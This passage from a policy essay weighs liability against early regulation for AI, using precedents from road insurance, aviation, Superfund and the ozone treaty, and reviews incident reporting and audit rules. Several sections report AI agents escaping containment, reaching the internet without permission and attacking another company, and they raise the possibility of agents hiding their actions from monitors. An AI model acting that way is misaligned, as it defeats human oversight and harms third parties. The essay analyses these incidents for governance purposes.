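The larger estimates are also open to doubt. A death is always serious enough for a lawsuit, so drivers who caused fatal crashes were still liable, and no-fault could have raised deaths only by making people less careful in general. Quebec and New Zealand went further and abolished lawsuits over road injuries altogether, and studies there also found more deaths. But Quebec began charging good and bad drivers similar premiums as well, so ending lawsuits may not have been the main reason there.

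If weakening drivers' liability through no-fault insurance did increase road deaths, it did so even though drivers still had to obey detailed rules and had their own lives to protect. That would make it the hardest case for anyone who wants to govern AI without liability. The studies that found no effect are only mildly reassuring for AI, because careless drivers risk dying in a crash, while staff who run a careless AI test usually face no physical danger from it.

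The Wharton authors would keep no-fault insurance but charge bad drivers much higher premiums. That would again give drivers a reason to be careful without a lawsuit after every crash, as experience rating does for employers.

Insurance alone can also make people less careful. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2%, presumably because people drive less carefully when someone else will pay. But they found no clear effect on deaths from the compulsory insurance laws themselves, which is a reason for caution about the estimate. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, linked higher minimum coverage requirements to more deaths, which is consistent with the estimate.

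Weil hopes that compulsory insurance would lead insurers to inspect AI companies' precautions. But Van Rooij and Brownlee report that company directors with liability insurance took bigger risks, and that insurers did not monitor the directors, according to interviews with insurance professionals. Compulsory cover for AI could make more money available to victims and still leave developers less careful, unless insurers monitored developers better.

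### Air accidents

When an airliner crashes, most countries investigate the cause separately from the question of who is to blame. The rule is in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) sets out the annex's central provisions: the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to "apportion blame or liability", and the investigating authority must be independent of the state's aviation regulators.

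Courts and prosecutors can still assign blame, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) says they must do so in proceedings separate from the accident investigation. Investigators also have to protect cockpit recordings and witness statements. A country can release these for other purposes only if a competent authority decides the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. Without that protection, a pilot who had made a mistake would have good reason to say nothing.

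A crash near Washington in December 1974 shows why the same idea extends to near misses. A TWA jet flew into a mountain ridge after its crew misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's pilots.

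The American aviation regulator set up a national reporting system in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports and began removing names from them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that an air passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training must explain a lot of this, and it is hard to isolate the contribution of blame-free investigation. The evidence that it helps is mostly that investigators keep finding faults that manufacturers and airlines then fix. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety* also says that the rule and the investigators'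 independence together let them review crucial evidence.

Airlines still have to pay damages. Under a 1999 treaty, an airline is liable for up to roughly $200,000 for each passenger killed or injured on an international flight, even if it was not at fault, and for more unless it can show that it was not negligent. Aviation is a good precedent for investigating accidents without assigning blame, but not for dropping liability.

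### Superfund

In the 1970s, families in the Love Canal neighbourhood of Niagara Falls learned that they lived beside about 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. Similar dumps existed across the United States. Many companies had used the same sites, records were often missing, and much of the dumping had been legal at the time.

Congress responded in December 1980 with the law known as Superfund. It can make four groups pay for a clean-up: the current owner of a site, those who owned it at the time of the dumping, companies that sent waste there, and transporters that chose the site. They can be liable even if they were not careless, and even if the dumping happened before the law existed. If nobody can separate one company's pollution from another's, the government can demand the whole cost from any of them. That company can then sue the others for their shares.

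The US approach to cleaning up contaminated sites comes close to acting first and settling responsibility later. The Environmental Protection Agency can order a clean-up, and companies generally cannot challenge the order in court until the agency tries to enforce it. Taxes on oil and chemicals originally paid for sites where no company was left that could pay.

The EPA has placed about 1,800 polluted sites on its list of the worst and removed roughly a quarter of them after clean-up. Work on many others is largely finished, but clean-up has often taken more than a decade. Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found that, before clean-up, the risk of birth defects was 20–25% higher for births within two kilometres of a site than for births slightly further away. But Greenstone and Justin Gallagher compared sites that made the original list with sites that narrowly missed it,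 and found that clean-ups did little for local house prices.

The law also led to much litigation. Researchers at RAND found that in the late 1980s insurers spent 88% of their Superfund money on lawyers and other transaction costs, mostly in disputes with policyholders over who had to pay. The large industrial firms in the study spent 21% of theirs on transaction costs. Congress had settled who was liable to the government, but not how the companies and their insurers would divide the bill.

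Superfund shows that a government can collect money for cleanup without proving fault. It is weaker evidence about prevention, since a law cannot deter dumping that has already happened. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that an older review of four studies on environmental liability found no conclusive evidence that such liability deters pollution. An AI company that had to pay for past incidents could still change how it runs its next test, but it might be unable to reverse the leak of a model, however much it spent.

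### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators reached agreement before scientists had settled what caused the hole over Antarctica:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argue that CFCs could destroy ozone |
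| March 1985 | Countries agree in Vienna to cooperate on research, without setting limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole |
| 16 September 1987 | 24 countries and the European Community sign the Montreal Protocol |
| End of September 1987 | Researchers announce early results from flights into the hole, which strongly implicate chlorine from CFCs |
| March 1988 | An international panel of scientists confirms the link |
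| January 1989 | The protocol takes effect |
| June 1990 | Countries agree to end CFC production by 2000 |

During the Montreal Protocol negotiations, some scientists still thought winds or the solar cycle could explain the Antarctic ozone hole. The negotiators largely set the hole aside and relied on the general theory that CFCs would thin the ozone layer worldwide. They agreed to halve CFC consumption by 1998 and to review the limits at least every four years. When the evidence became stronger, they could tighten the existing treaty.

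Countries have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals the Montreal Protocol controls, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close around 2066. The treaty is probably the best example of a rule adopted before the facts were settled. But the open question was scientific, and researchers mostly answered it within months by collecting data, which would not settle philosophers' disagreement about AI and responsibility.

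The treaty negotiations did involve one dispute about responsibility. Poorer countries argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the remedy. The negotiators gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to finance those countries' switch to other chemicals, all without anyone having to admit blame.

### Whether somebody has to bear the cost

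In most of these cases someone did pay. Employers paid for injuries, airlines pay the families of passengers, and companies paid for much of the Superfund clean-up. Where a reform made careless people pay less, as it did for road accidents, there is some evidence that more people died.

Coal mining shows that a payment rule improves safety only if it gives someone who can prevent accidents a reason to take care. Mine owners paid more after the reform, but deaths still rose because the owners could not prevent the accidents cheaply. Laws that kept negligence lawsuits but made them easier for miners to win were also associated with a 20% rise in deaths.

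The ozone treaty worked without making anyone pay damages. Producers had to cut their output, which governments could measure. (The limits also raised prices, which could have given producers a windfall, so Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990.) Counting tons of a chemical is much easier than checking whether millions of drivers are paying attention. This suggests that advance rules can work without liability where inspectors can easily check compliance, and that liability matters more for the kinds of care they can't see.

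The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and that regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. Frontier AI developers fit both descriptions, so by his reasoning they need both liability and regulation.

Five well-known cases cannot show how often early rules succeed, any more than the fifty mechanisms in "Who Can Say No?" can.

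### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI has few developers, just as CFCs had few large producers. This makes it easier to identify and inspect the companies a rule binds. It also makes experience rating harder, because insurers can learn which precautions work from thousands of factories but not from five or six AI companies, where one unusual accident could change everybody's premiums.

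AI also changes much faster. Fishback needed 28 years of data to measure what happened in the mines, and coal mining was still much the same industry at the end. A study comparing AI agents from 2026 and 2036 would be comparing very different things. The four-year reviews that suited the ozone treaty would be too slow for AI.

None of the payment schemes copes well with a loss larger than the payer can cover. Workers' compensation handles injuries one at a time. Superfund comes closest, because its taxes paid to clean up sites that bankrupt companies had left behind, but that cleanup could wait while Congress raised the money. For an AI catastrophe that nobody could repair, the ozone treaty seems a better guide, because it restricted the dangerous activity itself.

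A developer whose agents work in thousands of separate environments is a little like a mine owner whose miners work out of sight. But the miners took more risks because they expected compensation for injuries, and AI agents have no such incentive. Software can also read agents' logs far more cheaply than a supervisor could walk through a mine. In that respect, OpenAI's tests were more like a factory than a coal mine, so making the company pay should have encouraged it to use the monitors it left out in July.

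If agents learn to hide what they are doing from monitors, developers might decide, as the mine owners did, that paying for accidents costs less than preventing them. Strict liability would not change that decision, so a government that wanted fewer accidents would have to require the precautions or restrict the tests.

### Evidence that AI could provide

Researchers can't simply copy the road studies, because the same few developers operate in every American state. California's law probably affects how OpenAI tests its models everywhere, so there is no unaffected state to use as a comparison.

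The EU's revised product liability rules offer a better opportunity, because only individuals can claim under them. Researchers could track whether companies add safeguards to consumer products sooner than to similar tools they sell only to firms. Many of these products run on the same models, so the comparison would have to focus on the software and permissions around the models.

A second test could come from laws that reduce liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their tools if they published certain information about their models. This is fairly close to no-fault car insurance, since it keeps a rule while weakening liability. If such a law passed and serious errors became more common in the protected products but not in others, the evidence from no-fault insurance would look much more relevant to AI.

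Reported incidents would be a poor measure of safety in any of these studies. Fishback and Kantor note that reports of non-fatal accidents rose enormously after workers' compensation began, partly because people now had a reason to report them. A new reporting duty for AI could likewise make safety appear to get worse. A better measure would be how often agents escape when outside testers run the same containment test on every developer's agents at regular intervals, without telling the developers which runs count.

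If the escape rate fell after regulators began fining companies that lacked monitors, while courts were still deciding who was responsible for what happened in July, that would support governing conduct first. If it fell just as much at companies whose monitoring duty carried no penalty, bearing the cost would matter less than the older cases suggest. If fines made no difference but the rate dropped soon after a court ordered a developer to pay large damages, supporters of liability law would have the better case.

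## What delay costs and what haste costs

While a government waited for studies like these before making rules, companies would keep releasing new AI systems. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the general problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its direction, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, people and companies depend on the technology and, in his words, "control has become costly and slow".

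Collingridge thought control was possible and proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers who cite the dilemma rarely engage with them. He advised governments to keep several options open and to prefer decisions they can correct. For example, a system of many small power stations is easier to change than one of a few huge ones. The same advice applies to rules, since a reporting duty that lapses after two years is easier to correct than a permanent ban.

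Since 1980, governments have regulated new technologies better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of about forty years of regulation, finds that governments did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of engine emits pollutants that scientists already understand. They also did well with aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are hard to predict but technically competent organisations can build in several layers of safety. They had more trouble with technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined.

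General-purpose AI has poorly defined capabilities, but frontier developers are few and technically able, much like nuclear operators. These developers are probably easier to control now than they will be once similar models are cheap to train or anyone can download them. According to the review, regulating late works only if the damage is neither sudden nor permanent. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before cleaning up their exhaust, and could wait because air pollution clears once the emissions stop.

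### When waiting is worth it

A rule and the harm it is meant to prevent can both have irreversible effects. Dikos (2007) gives the example of the requirement for oil tankers to have double hulls, which committed shipowners to large investments while the benefits were still uncertain. Such commitments are a reason to wait. Permanent harm, such as the extinction of a species, is a reason to act early. The economist Charles Sims reports that in environmental policy the irreversible effects of the rule are often larger than those of the harm, partly because governments find it politically hard to change a rule once they have made it.

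Testing and reporting rules for AI that turn out to be unnecessary will probably waste less money than unnecessary rules that make shipowners scrap tankers. A company can stop writing reports much more easily than a shipowner can replace a scrapped tanker.

A simple example shows how these costs combine, using invented numbers in arbitrary units. A permanent rule costs 10. The chance that a danger is real is 0.1, and everyone will find out after one period. If it is real, waiting allows harm of 60 during that period, and the government then adopts the permanent rule anyway. An interim rule costs 3, prevents all of that harm, and lapses if there turns out to be no danger. The expected costs are:

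- **Permanent rule now:** 10
- **Wait:** 0.1 × (60 + 10) = 7
- **Interim rule, then decide:** 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4

The interim rule is cheapest. It is better than waiting because it costs 3 and prevents an expected harm of 6 (0.1 × 60). It is better than the permanent rule because the government will probably never have to pay the 10.

Other numbers give other answers:

| Change to the example | Permanent rule now | Wait | Interim rule |
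|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| The chance of danger is 0.03 | 10 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Waiting allows harm of only 20 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| The interim rule costs 7 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| The interim rule prevents only 40% of the harm | 10 | 7 | 7.6 |
| The chance of danger is 0.8 | 10 | 56 | 11 |

Waiting is best if the danger is unlikely, if little harm can happen in the meantime, or if the only available interim rule is expensive or doesn't work well. If the danger is nearly certain, the government should skip the interim rule and adopt the permanent one.

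The example also assumes that legislators let an unnecessary interim rule lapse. If they made it permanent instead, they would waste another 10. Waiting would be better than the interim rule if they made this mistake more than a third of the time. This seems to be the best argument against interim rules, and it makes the terms on which a rule expires almost as important as what it requires.

However, waiting can do more harm than the example allows. Suppose that after one period people depend on the technology so heavily that even a permanent rule cannot prevent a further 100 of harm. The loss from waiting is then 0.1 × (60 + 10 + 100) = 17, which is worse than the loss from adopting the permanent rule at once.

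Waiting may also produce no new information, and the government then faces the same choice a period later. The interim rule is still better than doing nothing, but four periods of it would cost 12, more than the permanent rule. A government that keeps renewing an interim rule without learning anything should eventually make a final decision.

### What it is worth to know who is responsible

The value of information is how much learning an unknown fact before making a decision would improve the expected outcome. In the example, a government that knew from the start whether the danger was real would pay for the permanent rule only if it was needed, at an expected cost of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Without knowing, the lowest expected cost it can achieve is 4. Finding out immediately is therefore worth 4 − 1 = 3, and the government should be willing to spend up to that much on research that would tell it.

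The same test applies to responsibility. Suppose nobody knows whether an agent's developer or the customer using it is responsible for what it does. If the best rule in either case is to make the developer monitor its tests, knowing who is responsible doesn't help in choosing the rule, though it may still matter to victims or philosophers.

Other decisions do depend on who is responsible. Suppose a legislator has to make either developers or customers pay into a compensation fund. Choosing the right group means a loss of 2, and choosing the wrong one means a loss of 5, counting the unfairness and the trouble of changing it later. If each group is equally likely to be the right one, choosing now has an expected loss of 3.5. Knowing the answer first would reduce this to 2, so the answer is worth 1.5. If courts or philosophers have only a one in five chance of finding it during the wait, waiting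 is worth 0.3.

A government that delayed its safety rule until it could decide about the compensation fund would lose more than it gained. In the main example, waiting costs 3 more than adopting the interim rule, and even a certain answer about the fund is worth only half that. The government can avoid this loss by adopting the safety rule now and deciding about the fund later.

One objection is that investigating blame can uncover facts that change the rule. An inquiry into the July incident might find that a software supplier could have prevented the break-in more cheaply than OpenAI, which would be a good reason to give the supplier a duty too. But investigators can report that finding before anyone agrees on who was to blame.

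Some people will also object to weighing fairness against other concerns at all, but that objection is much stronger against punishment than against a duty to keep records.

### Warnings that governments ignored

In 1924 about 15 workers who made leaded petrol died of lead poisoning. The next year Yandell Henderson, who chaired a medical research board for the US aviation service, warned that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed the danger (quoted in slides from CCCEP, 2015). The United States did not finish banning leaded petrol for cars until 1996.

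The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects histories like this in two volumes, published in 2001 and 2013. In most of these histories, somebody gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the consequences in the first volume range from hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos, to the collapse of fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland. The agency asked contributors to that volume to judge each decision by the standards of its time, not with hindsight.

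More information would not necessarily have helped. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* recalls that the first volume suggested that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. If the same is true of AI, a legislature that says it is waiting until it is settled who is responsible may find another reason to wait once that is settled.

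These histories show how much harm delay can do, but not how often early warnings turn out to be right, because the agency mostly chose cases where they had. It looked for false alarms for the first volume and found none strong enough to include. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports a more thorough search. They collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and checked each against the scientific evidence.

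Only four met their definition of a false alarm. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third scientists still didn't know. In the rest, governments had never regulated the supposed danger, or critics had considered only part of the risk, or the real difficulty was that reducing one risk would increase another. The four false alarms were:

- a mass vaccination against swine flu in the United States in 1976
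- American warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener
- the reluctance of American regulators to allow food irradiation, which kills germs
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned

The 88 cases are a list of complaints rather than a sample of rules, so the 5% figure does not show what share of precautionary rules are unnecessary. The definition of a false alarm is also strict, because it requires at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. Cambridge Network carried an article criticising the definition for excluding too much. For example, a rule that cost a billion dollars and removed a tiny but real risk would not count as a false alarm, although many people would call it a waste.

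Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. This goes further than their evidence, but the evidence is still informative because critics who were looking for needless rules found so few clear examples.

### How fast AI changes and how fast laws do

Early rules can work better than later ones, even though governments know less when they make them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to other complex systems in which a small failure can spread. In a pandemic, for example, closing borders does the most good at the start, when governments know least about the disease. By the time the disease has spread everywhere, they know much more, but closing borders no longer helps much.

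This analogy is imperfect because epidemiologists can measure how fast a disease spreads, while nobody has a similar figure for AI failures. The July incident still fits it fairly well, because stopping the tests on 27 June would have been much easier than investigating and cleaning up afterwards.

Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. When the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the best model on the index scored about 132, less than 7 points above GPT-4, which had been released 17 months earlier. By November 2025 the best score was 154.

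The Act took much longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and its most detailed duties will not start until December 2027. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. A slow law can therefore leave people unprotected for years, and it can be regulating the wrong technology by the time it takes effect.

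Narrower laws can pass more quickly. California introduced and passed SB 53, its law on frontier developers, within nine months in 2025. If a legislature worries that AI will change faster than the law, it can write a short law and plan to revise it. Kolt and colleagues recommend rules that adapt in this way. They note that the main AI frameworks allow for changes but don't specify what information should lead to one. They don't necessarily consider this a fault, because nobody can list every contingency in advance.

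### What hasty rules have cost

Swine flu is the best-documented false alarm of the four. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population and set aside $135 million for vaccines. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million of 200 million Americans got the vaccine. Several hundred of them developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and some died.

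The decision was more reasonable than it looks now. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar financial loss, spending $135 million made sense as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%, leaving aside the vaccine's side effects. Good precautions sometimes turn out to be unnecessary.

The government's mistake was probably to overlook a less drastic option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. One member of the advisory committee suggested this, but according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed it. Some members reportedly thought distribution would take too long. That was a serious objection, but the government could have tried to speed up distribution before deciding to inject everyone.

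American regulators handled nitrites in meat better. Nitrites prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that nitrites could form cancer-causing chemicals. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture limited the amount of nitrites instead of banning them, and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the department starting its monitoring programme, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the cancer-causing chemicals. A ban would probably have caused some deaths from botulism.

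The most serious objection to early caution concerns nuclear power. *Social Control of Technological Risks* estimates that pollution from American coal power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. The Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon after it happened, and scientists expect about 4,000 more to die early of cancer. If fear of accidents stopped the United States from replacing coal with nuclear power, caution caused far more deaths than it prevented.

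Hansen and Tickner reply that the American nuclear industry declined mainly for economic reasons. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, companies had put off 122 of 191 planned plants. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. But safety rules also raised the cost of building plants, so it is hard to say how many of the coal deaths resulted from regulation.

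Emergency measures can also kill people directly. According to the same review, the disruption caused by the evacuation after the 2011 Fukushima accident killed about fifty ill and elderly people. The review's estimate of deaths from radiation is close to zero, but partly because the evacuation kept people away from it. A slower, better-planned evacuation of hospitals might have saved some of those patients.

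The clearest measured losses from regulating software come from data protection law. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, led about a third of apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps presumably misused people's data, so losing them was what the law intended. But a broad AI rule that did not exempt small developers could have a similar effect on them.

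### Slowing adoption while learning

Governments can also slow the spread of a technology while they learn about its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

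In simplified form, a sector should switch when

yearly gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of getting stuck × loss if stuck

Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one does, it happens after 20 years on average, so the chance in the first year is about 1% (0.2 × 1/20). A sector has a 50% chance of getting stuck, and the damage is one to five times the sector's output. With these numbers, the economy should take about 40 years to switch completely.

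If the new technology improves faster, the economy should take even longer to switch to it, almost 60 years. In the model, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay matters less when the future gains are so large. But if the possible damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster improvement is a reason to switch sooner.

In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use could correct this, or a rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt it first and makes the most dangerous ones wait. Governments would need a rough idea of the possible damage in each sector, but they would not have to decide who would be to blame for it.

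The 40-year wait should not be read as advice about AI. The example assumes that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so switching gains nothing at first. Under the model's formula, even the safest sectors should wait about 18 years in the slower-growth case. AI is already better than the alternatives at many tasks, which would shorten the wait. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the right numbers are very uncertain and that their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

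The most doubtful assumption is that society learns about the danger equally fast no matter how many people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people more, and that faster adoption might be best if rules could prevent misuse. Gans (2024) argues that if people learn about harms mainly by using AI, delaying its use also delays the learning. The July incident supports both sides. People learned a lot from it, but they could have learned much of the same from a better-monitored test, without a break-in at another company.

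Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way to learn with less risk. A regulator first decides whether a new system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then uses the trial results to approve or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each developer expects.

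Other work favours acting after harm occurs. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models a choice between two lines of research when nobody is sure which is harmful, and finds that liability has advantages over rules made in advance. Courts don't have to guess which technology is dangerous, though liability does little about harm too large for the company to pay for.

### The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties

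The European Union recently chose to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems. The AI Act calls a system high-risk if people use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or lending, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product. Companies that make these systems have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards explaining how to comply were late.

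The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. It became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It justifies the delay on the grounds that standards were missing, member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and compliance costs could rise significantly. As of December 2026 the new dates stand, so the first group of duties is a year away.

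None of these reasons concerns who is responsible for what AI does. The Act had already divided its duties between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. The EU was waiting for technical instructions, which committees can finish. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, work on them is continuing.

The postponement is some evidence that haste does harm, because legislators set a deadline before they knew whether anyone could meet it. Companies that prepared on time spent money on duties that were then postponed, while those that waited saved it, so companies may ignore the next deadline. The regulation describes the burden as heavier than expected but gives no figure for it. It also does not estimate how much the delay will harm job applicants or borrowers whom a faulty system treats unfairly in the meantime.

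Some effects of the delay will outlast it. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Companies therefore have 16 more months to launch hiring software that may stay exempt for years. This is a small example of Collingridge's problem, in which waiting makes a technology harder to control later.

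The Commission wanted to start the duties once the standards and other support were ready, but legislators insisted on fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates seem better because companies help write the standards, and a start date that depended on the standards would have given companies a reason to work slowly. But the standards may be late again, and the EU would then have to choose between another delay and duties that companies don't know how to meet.

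The EU did not postpone everything. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the same regulation added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The EU could also have kept the high-risk duties that companies can meet without a detailed standard, such as basic logging, and postponed only the rest.

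## Which governance actions follow

To split a law like this, legislators have to judge each duty separately. Four questions help:

1. Does the measure make sense whoever turns out to be responsible? If so, legislators gain nothing by holding it back until they know.
2. Can a government undo it? The harder that is, the more evidence legislators should want first.
3. Does it produce knowledge that later decisions need? If so, it should start early, because the knowledge takes time to build up.
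4. How soon does the chance to adopt it pass? Some measures would work as well in five years as now, while others are useless after the event they should have prevented.

The four tests follow from the harm that delay can do. When a danger is uncertain, a rule that imposes little burden and can lapse often does better than waiting or making a permanent rule. The tests don't cover how well a measure works, so a requirement to fill out a pointless form could pass all four. A drastic measure could fail some of them and still be right if the danger were near and likely enough.

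### What current laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that only their own staff use. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

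New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, would add regular reports on a company's overall risks and regular checks by independent evaluators.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance gives them two to fifteen days to report an incident, depending on the harm. It also requires technical documentation for EU officials to review (CIO Dive). Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level is voluntary, while EU law requires some policy of this kind.

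These laws are weakest for models that companies use internally. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU Act, but the framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", while it covers the models OpenAI has released. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws, directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An order can't repeal a state law, and states led by both parties kept legislating, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but any bill they pass will have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Strict federal rules and a broad federal ban on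 state rules therefore both look unlikely in 2027.

### Incident reporting

Under an incident rule, a developer tells a regulator when one of its AI systems does something dangerous, and the regulator can warn the other developers. TWA's pilots received no such warning in 1974. Complying with the rule mostly takes staff time at the developer.

The existing rules cover too few incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent reaching the internet without permission, as one of OpenAI's did on 26 May, would probably not count.

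A better rule would cover near misses, including any agent that gets into a network or computer it was supposed to stay out of. California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If four other developers had similar records, a regulator would have received about 400 reports, few enough for a small office to read.

Companies will object that reporting incidents would give evidence to people who want to sue them. Regulators could go easier on companies that report promptly, as they do with pilots. A published report could also help attackers exploit a flaw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have companies disclose serious incidents publicly but give the sensitive details only to evaluators or regulators.

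Reporting AI incidents doesn't require agreement on who is responsible for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up an incident hotline with China, and the two governments are unlikely to agree on whom to blame for an AI accident.

### Logs and identifiers

A company can report only what it has recorded. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job on their chips. For each research job, the log would show who owned it, what code and data it used, which agent started it, and which other jobs and agents it started. This would help with the problem of many hands, because an investigator could trace a harmful action back through these jobs and agents to a person.

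Dean and Larsen suggest that each company publish a summary of its computing use every two weeks and have an outside auditor check it. The summary would describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those the company says don't improve capabilities, so that readers could spot mislabelled ones. They would start by putting these summaries into companies' SB 53 frameworks, because they want false reporting to be punishable. They admit that executives could still lie, employees could deceive the executives, and a company could do its research on somebody else's computers.

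Logs of customers' conversations also raise a privacy problem. Dean and Larsen would leave out a customer's transcripts if the company had promised not to keep that customer's data. This seems right, although it would give criminal customers an obvious way to hide their conversations.

Identifiers let outsiders know whose agent has contacted them. They are harder to undo than internal logs, because banks and websites would have to build systems around whichever credential became standard. People could also run agents on their own computers without one. Legislators could start with a simpler step by requiring each frontier developer to keep an emergency contact who can search its records, including those of its research agents. Such a requirement would have given Hugging Face someone to call in July.

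### Outside evaluators

Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI labs with much the same access as employees. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares them to the examiners who work on site at banks and check that safety practices match what the bank has described. The lab has to give up some secrecy and staff time, and somebody has to pay the evaluators without making them dependent on the lab.

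The usual objection is that evaluators who spend years inside a company come to share its views. Regulators could move them between companies, though few people are qualified for the work and most of the alternative jobs are at the labs. Still, giving evaluators a legal right of access would improve on July's investigation, in which OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine.

Anthropic has voluntarily started working with embedded evaluators. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of AI companies signed, supports similar steps across the industry. The first American audit requirement, in Illinois, is more than a year away. OpenAI has backed two California bills that could help: SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

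A law can end an evaluator's access at any time, although the evaluator will still know the company's secrets. But the chance to learn from a particular model is temporary, since nobody can observe a training run after it has finished.

### A decision owner and a tested stop

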